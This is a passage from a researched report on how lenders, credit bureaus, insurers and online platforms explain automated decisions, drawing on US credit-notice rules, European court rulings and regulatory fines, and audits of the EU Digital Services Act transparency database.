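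Ranking the reasons also requires a common scale. To decide whether an applicant's income or time in the job is further from the norm, a lender has to convert dollars and years into the same unit, usually at a rate derived from its own data. If one lender treats $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment and another uses $10,000, they could give the same person different reasons. Neither rate reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to earn the money or stay another year. A points table supplies a common unit, but points measure the risk to the lender, and 15 points lost for enquiries may be much easier to recover than 15 lost for debt.

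The explanation also doesn't account for the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just to help a credit application. And if the letter mentions income and debt but not length of employment, the applicant has no warning that changing jobs could undo the benefit of a higher salary.

Finally, the applicant has to assume that the lender won't retrain its model, that there is only one interest rate to aim for, and that moving in the suggested direction always helps. If the model scores a middle range highest, an applicant who overshoots it may end up worse off.

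A lender can at least fix the problem of direction by constraining its model so that, for instance, more late payments can never improve a score. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should do this. In their simulation, the constrained network ranked new customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one, so the constraint needn't make a model less accurate. The commentary doesn't require such a constraint, though.

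Barocas and colleagues use constructed examples and don't estimate how often these assumptions fail for real applicants. But a lender can follow every rule in the commentary without checking any of the assumptions.

### How specific is specific enough?

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976 both to prevent discrimination and to educate consumers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which calls the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, because a creditor who has to give reasons is less likely to discriminate. A vague reason defeats this purpose because a lender can give it no matter what the real reason was.

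The CFPB has cited *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, a 1983 federal appeals court decision, for the principle that notices should help people understand a refusal, improve their credit and correct mistakes.

For a time, the CFPB stressed how little the rules required. Its 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, said the existing framework had "built-in flexibility" that could suit artificial intelligence. Creditors didn't have to explain how a factor had counted against an applicant or how it related to creditworthiness, or use any particular list of reasons. The agency suggested this could help lenders whose models relied on "non-intuitive relationships". It also acknowledged doubts about how the 1982 ranking methods applied to such models, and about the accuracy of the techniques for explaining the models. In 2021 *Consumer Compliance Outlook* repeated this interpretation for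 banks.

The agency changed its emphasis in May 2022, when it stated in Circular 2022-03 that the notice duty applies in full however complex the model is. Creditors may not use a technology that leaves them unable to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a note added to its 2020 post, the agency called the earlier description "incomplete" and referred readers to the circular.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) addresses how lenders word their reasons for refusing credit. According to the agency, a lender whose model refuses someone because of their profession would probably break the law by giving the reason as "insufficient projected income", even if the lender sees profession as a question of future earnings.

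Its other main example was "purchasing history". A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or its location. This had a real precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged in a complaint that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

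Lenders objected that the circulars asked for more than the official sample form. The objection is weak for the profession example, because "type of occupation" is one of the reasons printed on Form C-3, the sample letter for applicants refused by a scoring system. A lender that wrote "insufficient projected income" instead would replace an accurate reason with an inaccurate one, which the appendix already forbids.

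The objection is stronger for the shopping example. "Purchasing history" is accurate and about as specific as "type of occupation", which doesn't tell the applicant which occupations count against her. Nothing on the sample forms is as detailed as the type and location of a shop. The agency could reply that the forms cover only the factors lenders most commonly consider. It also argued that precision matters more when a factor is surprising, because the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor relates to creditworthiness. A refused applicant is much less likely to guess why a lender cares about her shopping than why it cares about late payments.

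The circulars were non-binding policy statements, and the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, all listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency gives three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). It now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It is cutting back its enforcement, so it has less need for guidance. And it sees no reason to keep non-binding documents merely because companies had relied on them.

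The agency also said that many of its guidance documents had misread the law. Its two examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages, not credit refusals. It didn't explain what, if anything, was wrong with its reading of "specific". It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said that in the meantime it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance.

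The rules that the circulars interpreted are still binding. Shanklin and colleagues report that a final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law through a policy that disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it to. The final rule did not change the notice requirements.

### What enforcement has found

Before it withdrew its circulars, the federal agency had brought cases over false reasons as well as vague ones. In November 2023 it entered into a consent order with a major bank. Asurity reports that the agency accused the bank of failing to give applicants an accurate and adequate statement of reasons. Other regulators can also act, and a state did so two months after the agency withdrew the circulars.

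On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state relied on its own consumer protection law and treated breaches of the federal notice rules as breaches of that law. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has tested them because the company settled.

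The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons for the letter from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including their school's rank, their type of degree and the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. When the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked a different one from the menu, so the letter gave the wrong reason.

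Earnest also used a second model to generate reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, as it sometimes did, the company asked an employee to work out why the lending model had refused the application. The employee had no insight into that either, so nobody at the lender may have known the true reason, though the applicant would still have received a letter with a reason on it.

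The reasons missing from the menu also matter for Congress's other aim, preventing discrimination. The state alleged that Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, which ended in September 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. An applicant who read "default rate at your school" might well have asked why other students' debts counted against her, but she had no cause to ask if the letter gave some other reason from the menu.

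Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions and can check that each reason on every notice it sends is accurate. It must keep a record of each automated decision for four years, and it can no longer use school rank or the cohort default rate. The reasons it gives applicants must be specific and accurate, as federal law already required, but it still doesn't have to tell them how or why a factor counted against them.

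## What have European courts and regulators rejected as too vague?

Unlike US credit law, the GDPR has no checklist of acceptable reasons. When someone complains that a reply was uninformative, a court or data protection authority has to decide whether it contained "meaningful information about the logic involved". *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) reviews such decisions from across the EU and discusses the questions they raise about scope (whether the duty to explain applies), content (what the explanation must include) and balancing (how to weigh the duty against interests such as trade secrecy). Vagueness is a question of content, which the courts in several cases never considered because they found that the duty didn't apply.

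### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

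Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that she couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. She couldn't tell from "equal weighting" whether, say, her age or her address had counted against her, and the company could have described the weighting the same way to anyone it scored like this.

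The reply may also have been false. The company sent CK a score that suggested very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

CK had won, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how much of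 this the GDPR requires.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the specific result. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for them.

The CJEU held that a company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated to explain. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an answer that told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the refused card applicant, the sentence about recovering 30 points by lowering her balances would be such an answer. The CJEU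 did not make this kind of answer compulsory.

A bare list of data probably isn't enough, since it doesn't describe a procedure or a principle. The English text of the judgment does leave room for one, because it says the person must be able to understand "which of his or her personal data have been used", and a list would achieve that. But the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". German was the language of the case, and a German court that has since applied the judgment also asks how the company used the data.

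To comply, Dun & Bradstreet would therefore have had to tell CK which of her data it used and how they produced the score behind the refusal. The CJEU added that if this score differed from the one the company had sent her, it must also explain the difference.

In the same judgment, the CJEU ruled that when a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a member state can't decide this in advance, because the regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

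Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the judgment could leave people with explanations that calm them without helping them contest anything. The company chooses and writes the explanation, and has an interest in avoiding accountability. Outsiders may be unable to check the explanation because the formula is excluded as too technical. For some complex models, different explanation techniques can also contradict each other. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation".

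That claim seems too strong as a reading of the law. A false account doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", and the CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to account for the discrepancy. But the claim fairly describes what people can prove. CK had grounds for suspicion only because a very good score doesn't fit with a refusal. If the company had sent her a plausible but false reason, she would have had nothing to compare it with.

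Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to delay cases, since regulators and courts are already overloaded. CK's case did not involve that procedure, yet the CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had first found in her favour.

### When a score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the score, and the phone company had turned CK down. The CJEU paused her case until it had ruled on the same problem in SCHUFA.

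In that case a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that a score can itself be a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Hoffmann, in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, welcomes this but points out that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove whether it was.

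National courts have since asked for very different amounts of proof. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg inferred in March 2025 from the commercial use of SCHUFA's score and several letters from banks that the score was decisive. The court accepted that the score did not have to be the only reason for a refusal.

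Austria's highest administrative court is much stricter about proof that a decision was made. In a case the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided on 11 June, a man had asked a credit bureau in 2021 to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. Such a company can use a score to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and its software can automatically refuse these options if the score is poor. The data protection authority had ordered the bureau to explain, and a lower court had upheld the order because the bureau's scores generally play a decisive role for its customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling because the mere possibility of a decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that the retailer made any decision about this man or that it affected him.

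This requirement fits the wording of the GDPR, which ties the duty to explain the logic to an automated decision. But it can be hard to satisfy, because a person may need an explanation to find out whether the law entitles him to one. For example, a shopper who is offered only payment in advance may not realise that the website looked up a score, or that the score determined his payment options.

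The same lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, had been applying the CJEU's standard for about a year. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in August 2025 the court ruled that a credit agency must explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied. Austrian claimants can still rely on that standard, but they must first show that someone used the score to make a specific decision about them.

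### General answers about scoring

In Berlin, a man with a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income applied to a bank for a credit card. The bank's system collected his personal details, income and occupation, added information from outside sources, and rejected his application without giving a specific reason. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and would not say why it considered him a poor risk.

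Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for failing to adequately explain an automated refusal to an applicant. The authority's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, says he couldn't tell which data or criteria had led to the refusal, so he had no sensible way to contest it. The bank should have given him the main reasons, including specific information about the data, the deciding factors, and the criteria for refusal that applied to his case. The report doesn't name the bank, but the GDPR Enforcement Tracker identifies it as Deutsche Kreditbank.

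In setting the fine, the authority considered the bank's high turnover and its deliberate decision to design the application and information process this way, which is rare evidence of intent. It reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach and had already begun to change its process.

Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in similar circumstances. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately answer when they asked for reasons. The announcement doesn't quote the replies, so it is weaker evidence than the Berlin case of what wording regulators reject. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. The authority reduced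 the fine considerably because the company cooperated, and the company accepted it.

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain came from the administrative court in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, in the case of the woman whose dispute with SCHUFA had gone to the CJEU. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018 and that SCHUFA sent the lender a score of 85.96%. That score counted as a "significantly increased to high risk", although she had no record of missed payments and had kept up with a mortgage.

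She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It sent her a list of the types of data it generally uses and explanations from its public website, but declined to reveal the formula. It also said that people who apply for this kind of loan are generally more likely to default. That may well be true, but it applies equally to every applicant, including those who got the loan.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based, decided in 2020 that these answers were sufficient, but the court disagreed. According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the court ruled that abstract or general information is not enough and that SCHUFA must explain the procedures and principles it used to produce this woman's individual score. The commissioner must now take action against SCHUFA but may choose what action to take.

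PPC Land reports what a sufficient answer has to include:

- the categories of her data that SCHUFA actually used, and whether information about her neighbourhood was among them
- why those data help to predict whether someone will repay
- the factors in order of influence, starting with the one that affected her score most
- how changes to individual items would alter the score
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk

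The last item matters because a reader could easily mistake 86% for a good score. SCHUFA may still keep secret its formulas, the exact weights and the make-up of its comparison groups.

The court was not persuaded that SCHUFA needed secrecy, partly because of the company's own plans. In April 2025 SCHUFA had announced a new score that would use twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points for each criterion so that people could work out their own scores. The judges saw no plausible reason for a company about to publish its new scoring method in full to withhold an explanation of the old score. A credit bureau with no such plans might have a better argument. The court gave permission to appeal its ruling.

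Another German court went slightly further on weights. According to the editors' headnotes to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court judgment, a person is entitled to an intelligible account of which input data affected a score, how, and with what weight. A general account of the basis of calculation isn't enough, and trade secrecy is no defence. Also according to the headnotes, a person may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. It is unclear whether "weight" means an exact figure or whether a ranking like Wiesbaden's would be enough.

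Another Bavarian court, however, dismissed a similar claim because it found no automated decision in the case. It added that the company could in any event treat its algorithm as a trade secret. Germany has since added section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), the section provides the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring from November 2026 and makes the transparency requirements more specific.

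### Drivers and platform users

The ride-hailing company Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had broken its terms by committing fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers lost much of their income. Uber gave a reason, but a driver can hardly rebut an accusation of fraud without knowing which trips or behaviour it refers to.

The drivers initially lost their case against Uber because an Amsterdam court concluded in 2021 that the company's deactivations were not fully automated, so it did not have to explain the logic behind them (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In a parallel case against Ola, a rival company, the court did order an explanation. EU Law Analysis calls this the first time a court had required one for a fully automated decision under the GDPR, after many scholars had for years expected the provisions to remain unenforced.

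The Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers in three judgments on 4 April 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists the practices the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. An adequate answer to the drivers would have explained the logic behind these decisions. Drivers who object to such a decision are also entitled to a meaningful human review.

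Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account. This practice is known as shadowbanning because the platform usually doesn't announce it. Mekić asked X for his data and the logic behind any automated decisions, considered the reply inadequate, and sued under both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

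He won both cases in Amsterdam on consecutive days in July 2024, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. In the Digital Services Act case, X argued that it had notified him three times, but the court found that it had still failed to provide "a clear and specific statement of reasons", according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

The GDPR ruling was more specific. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X had to disclose the factors it had considered in the automated decision, its "reputation scores", the labels it had attached to the account, and the contents of Guano, an internal system that records moderation actions on an account. X had a month to comply or pay €4,000 a day. It supplied some information in August 2024, but on 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered it to give extensive access to the data, according to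 Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*.

Mekić would have learned much more from these internal records than from a better-written message, because a record made at the time of the decision shows what the system did, while a company writes an explanation afterwards and for an audience. But raw labels and scores can be as hard to understand as a formula, so they would probably need an explanation to meet the CJEU's later standard.

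In some cases companies gave no explanation at all, rather than a vague one. BDK Advokati describes a case in Ghent, also about shadowbanning, in which the court found that Meta had not told users that it made automated decisions, what logic it used, or what consequences the decisions had.

The same caution applies to by far the largest fine. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The second finding concerns the information Uber owed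 drivers in advance under Article 13, not its answer to a driver who asks what happened. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. The fine is therefore a poor guide to what a regulator would charge for a vague letter, and the Berlin and Hamburg fines are a better one.

### What a passing answer needs

The rulings and fines over vague answers come fairly close to a common standard. The explanation has to describe how the system actually reached the individual person's result, including which data affected it and how. It also has to be short and plain enough for the person to understand and use in a challenge.

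Of the six notices that the bank in the earlier example could send its refused card applicant, probably only the full account would meet this standard. It gives both deductions, the score she needed and a change that would have been enough to reach it. The restated outcome, the data list and the system description would fail for the same reason as the Berlin bank's reply, since the bank could send them to anyone it refused. "Your credit record" is hardly more specific. "Too many recent credit enquiries" is about her, but it omits her card balances, which lowered her score the most and which the Wiesbaden court would expect to see first.

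An explanation such as "Card balances; recent enquiries", which US rules allow, would probably fail too, because the German courts in Wiesbaden and Bayreuth require a company to say how the data affected the decision. The practical difference between the US and Europe may be smaller than this suggests, since US creditors must give their reasons without being asked, while people in these European cases had to request an explanation and often sue for it.

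Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. A judge can usually tell that a letter is generic by reading it and asking whether it would fit other applicants. Checking whether the letter describes what the system really did requires access to the model or its records, which is why the expert in CK's case asked for the formula and a list of other scores. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's requests or say what evidence a court should use instead.

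The courts also did not settle how much detail is enough. The Wiesbaden court's five items could fill several pages for a score with 250 possible factors, yet the CJEU also requires the explanation to be concise. No court has yet said how many factors a company may leave out. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the GDPR disputes to help clarify the AI Act's right to explanation, which leaves many of the same questions open.

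### Only people who complained

These cases began with people who had reason to think the decision was wrong. The man in Berlin had a good score and a high income, the Hamburg customers had good credit, and the woman in Wiesbaden had no missed payments. Someone with a patchy credit record who gets the same vague letter will probably blame the record for the refusal, even if the cause was something else. An applicant who gets a specific but false reason is even less likely to complain. Such cases are therefore a much better way to find vague answers than false ones.

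Complaints can also take years. The woman in Wiesbaden asked for an explanation in August 2018 and still hadn't received a sufficient one in November 2025. Her regulator rejected her complaint during that time, and if she had given up then, SCHUFA's answer would have stood. Authorities announce their fines but rarely publicise the complaints they reject, so the known cases probably overstate how often courts and regulators reject vague answers.

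Companies outside these cases also appear to send such letters. vzbv (2025) collected complaints from German consumers about refused loans and found that banks repeatedly used stock phrases, listing criteria that might play a role and possible grounds for a refusal without saying which had been decisive. The federation warns that its figures show only how the complaints it received were distributed, not how common the problem is. Measuring that would require notices from people who had not complained.

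## What do audits of real explanations find?

Court cases and fines start with complaints, but researchers have also collected explanations given to people with no particular grievance. They have had customers write to their insurers, downloaded hundreds of millions of platforms' statements of reasons, and bought adverts on Facebook to see how Facebook explained the adverts to the people who saw them.

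Researchers who audit enough explanations from one organisation can see whether it uses the same text for different cases. But they almost never know how the organisation actually made its decisions, so they can rarely show that an explanation is false.

### Twenty-six home insurers

For *Explaining automated decision-making: a multinational study of the GDPR right to meaningful information* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited one customer from each of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Between December 2018 and May 2021, the customers cited Article 15 of the GDPR and asked their insurers about the automated decisions behind their premiums.

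The researchers chose home insurance because companies sell similar policies and use little sensitive data, so volunteers would be willing to share the replies. They sent only one request per company because several similar letters might have alerted it to the study. They coded each reply by the pricing factors it named, such as address, age and claims history, and by what else it contained, such as contact details or a description of the process.

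Twenty-four of the 26 insurers replied. One in Finland and one in Poland never did. The fastest reply took two hours and the slowest took two and a half months. The replies ranged from 45 to 661 words, not counting attachments.

Outside Sweden, 17 insurers replied. Going by the study's country-by-country account, ten of them named kinds of data, such as postcode, age or type of home, without connecting them to the customer's own premium. Five others didn't name the kinds of data they used. Only two, both Danish, told customers which of their own details were used to set the price and the exact reductions it included. In Sweden, all seven insurers replied, most often naming address, age and family status. Two of them described in general terms how certain factors raise or lower premiums.

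One of the two detailed Danish replies contained entries such as "Number of people: 2" and "Roofing material: hard roof", but did not describe the company's method of calculation. Another Danish insurer explained that people in neighbourhoods with few burglaries pay less. This explanation is closer to the GDPR's wording, "the logic involved", but the insurer could have sent it to every customer. The customer who received the list of entries could check whether the company had the right roof.

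Some insurers denied making an automated decision. One Finnish company wrote that a price is only an offer, and another wrote that an insurance officer makes the final decision. A Polish company called the role of its software "auxiliary". If these insurers were right, they may have told their customers more than the law required.

Whether an insurer broke the law also depends on which language version of the law one reads. Dexe and colleagues found that the English text of Article 15 suggests the duty applies only to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, while the Swedish, Polish and Finnish texts more readily suggest that it applies to automated decisions in general. All the language versions are equally authentic. The study therefore shows that most of the insurers told their customers little, but it can't show how many of them broke the law.

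Many insurers also cited business secrecy, but those that did weren't consistently less forthcoming than the rest. Larger, older or customer-owned companies didn't give better answers either. With so few companies in each country, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The volunteers were mostly colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, so the sample isn't random. The researchers had only one reply per insurer, so they couldn't compare what the same company told two customers and had to judge from the wording alone whether a reply was specific to the person. They also couldn't check whether any reply was true, because they never saw the insurers' pricing models.

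Dexe and colleagues report a similar result from the same period. Sørum and Presthus (2020) sent access requests to 15 consumer companies, and none explained its algorithms or automated decisions. All these requests predate the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025, so they can't show whether companies' explanations have since improved. The German complaints about refused loans suggest that some companies were still using stock phrases in 2025.

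### What regulators think companies send

Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed regulators instead of companies. They sent a questionnaire to the data protection authorities of 30 European countries and received 21 responses. They also interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

One question asked authorities which of seven types of information companies generally provide when someone requests access and the processing involves automated decisions. Many authorities skipped it, so each type has only ten to twelve answers. All twelve authorities that answered about the data collected from the person said companies provide it. Seven of twelve said companies disclose the category or profile in which they have placed the person. Only three of ten said companies describe how their algorithms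 work, and none said they release the code.

The survey is weak evidence of how often companies explain their logic. It records the impressions of regulators, who hear mostly from people whose requests went badly. Custers and Heijne also treat the answers sometimes as what companies do and sometimes as what the authorities think companies should do. Still, its results are consistent with the insurance study's finding that people can get their data much more easily than an account of how a company used that data.

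At the time, none of the countries had specific guidance on the right to information about automated decisions, so a company that wanted to write a good reply would have had little official help.

### The EU's public database of reasons

Online platforms produce far more explanations than insurers do. Under Article 24(5) of the Digital Services Act, a platform that sends a user a statement of reasons must also submit it, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened on 25 September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted nearly 1.5 billion statements in its first 100 days, more than a billion of them from Google Shopping. Anyone can search the free text by keyword (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

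Each statement is a form, which the platform's software normally fills in. These are the fields that matter most for judging whether it explains anything:

| Field | What the platform enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms | Yes |
| Category | One value from a fixed list, such as "Violence" | Yes |
| Category specification | More precise keywords from a fixed list | No |
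| Legal or contractual ground | The law or rule, in up to 500 characters | Depends on the decision ground |
| Explanation of the ground | Why the content breaks the rule, in up to 2,000 characters | Depends on the decision ground |
| Link to the rule | A web address | No |
| Facts and circumstances | What the platform relied on, in up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
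| Automated decision | Not, partially or fully automated | Yes |

In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) compared the form with Article 17, which sets out what users must be told. They found that the form covers nearly everything except how to appeal. But only eight of the 33 fields they counted in January 2024 were always mandatory, and of those eight, only the facts field required a platform to write its own text.

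The database doesn't include the post, video or product, so a researcher who reads "this content broke our rules" doesn't know which content the platform means, though the user may. The message the user received could also contain more than the database entry. Researchers can see how platforms filled in the form, but they have to assume that users received something similar.

### The same paragraph 68 million times

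Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that 16 platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted just over half of them, and 99.5% of its statements, about 68 million, had the same paragraph in the facts field. According to that paragraph, the company considers "various information", including product data, website quality, merchant information and account history. This is a list of data like the one the bank could send its refused card applicant, and it would be equally true of a merchant whose product Google had approved.

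TikTok used one sentence in 98.5% of its statements: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." A user learns from this that TikTok wasn't acting on someone else's report, but not what was wrong with the video. Facebook and Instagram each used only two texts, one for content and one for accounts, and both texts stated only that the company had found a violation of its terms of use.

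Longer texts weren't necessarily more informative. Google Shopping's entries averaged 433 characters and Instagram's averaged 51, but a merchant would learn little about a particular product from either.

However, the facts field is only one part of a statement, and other parts can be more specific. In the field for the contractual ground, Google Shopping's most common entry was "Promotional overlay on image", which appeared in 37% of its statements about breaches of its terms. A merchant who reads that knows to remove a banner such as "50% off" from the photograph. TikTok's most common ground was harassment and bullying, at 33%, though another 26% of its entries cited only its Community Guidelines as a whole. A count of repeated text in the facts field alone would wrongly place Google Shopping among the least informative platforms.

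Facebook was vague about both contractual and legal grounds. It cited section 3.2 of its terms of service in every statement about a breach of its terms, and cited the same section as the legal ground when it classed content as illegal. Instagram and Booking.com also each cited a single contractual ground.

Some of the other legal grounds were equally uninformative. AliExpress, a Chinese-owned marketplace, entered "Illegal Content" as the legal ground in 67% of its statements about illegal content, which only repeated the finding. X's most common entry was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal label and isn't a law. YouTube sometimes named a type of law and a country, such as French hate speech law.

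Yet AliExpress also gave the most specific explanations in the collection. In its free text, it told one seller that the brand name of a numbered product "has been selected incorrectly", and another that a product looked too much like a particular logo. All the platforms together submitted 261,000 statements about illegal content in those ten days, and about 173,000 of these were AliExpress statements with detailed explanations. Most of those explanations were in Chinese, so they were more useful to sellers who read it.

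AliExpress's examples look like standard sentences into which software has inserted the product number and the problem. They show that a company can use templates without sending everyone the same reason. This matters because platforms could reasonably object that nobody can write millions of individual explanations a day. However, AliExpress submitted only about 0.5% of the statements in the sample, so its practice doesn't prove that Google Shopping could do the same at a hundred times the volume.

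Later studies don't suggest much improvement. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half the platforms it analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). Ranucci and colleagues also cite *In search of reason* (Klafkowska-Waśniowska and Drąg, 2025) for what they call the prevailing assessment, that platforms comply formally but provide little insight.

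Without the database, though, nobody outside these companies could have counted the repetitions. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million statements from eight social media platforms, treats it as a useful regulatory tool for researchers and civil society despite its shortcomings. No comparable database exists for insurance or credit.

### Broad grounds and catch-all categories

Platforms almost always justify a restriction by citing their own rules. Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements cited a breach of the platform's terms and 0.2% cited illegality. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) found the same split in 156 million statements from eight social media platforms over the database's first two months.

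For this figure, Kaushal and colleagues counted answers to the yes-or-no question of whether the content was illegal or merely against the terms. Ranucci and colleagues misread it as the share of statements filed under a catch-all category for unspecified breaches of the terms. A breach of the terms can be a specific reason, such as "Promotional overlay on image". Kaushal and colleagues worry more about legal certainty, because a platform can change its terms whenever it likes. That concern is fair, but it doesn't make the explanations generic.

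The category field is better evidence of vagueness. In 2023 platforms had to choose one of 14 categories, and Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that 49% of the statements used "Scope of platform service". Trujillo and colleagues point out that this category covered nudity, age limits, language requirements and prohibited goods, among other things. A user told only that a post was outside the scope of the service would not know which rule it broke.

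The optional keywords were supposed to make the category more precise. Trujillo and colleagues studied 353 million statements from the same eight platforms over the first 100 days and found that only half the platforms used keywords. YouTube attached one to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not yet finished matching its own rules to the list of keywords. Pinterest did better, attaching a keyword to about 88% of its statements, usually "adult sexual material".

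Poorly designed fields may be partly to blame. Ranucci and colleagues looked at the current list of 17 categories, which still includes a catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its official subcategories include nudity, age-specific restrictions and goods the platform doesn't permit. Other categories, such as those for protecting minors and for unsafe or prohibited products, already cover much of this. The catch-all is always a true answer, since anything a platform's terms prohibit breaches those terms, so a cautious compliance officer would have little reason to choose a more precise category.

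Ranucci and colleagues also tested how well the categories fit platforms' actual rules. They divided 447 policy documents from 31 online services into passages and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, match each passage to the categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the 6,225 matches, more than any other category. This result is not very reliable, because one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand and agreed with only about 30% of the model's matches and 12% of its catch-all matches. The overlap in the official list is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the list.

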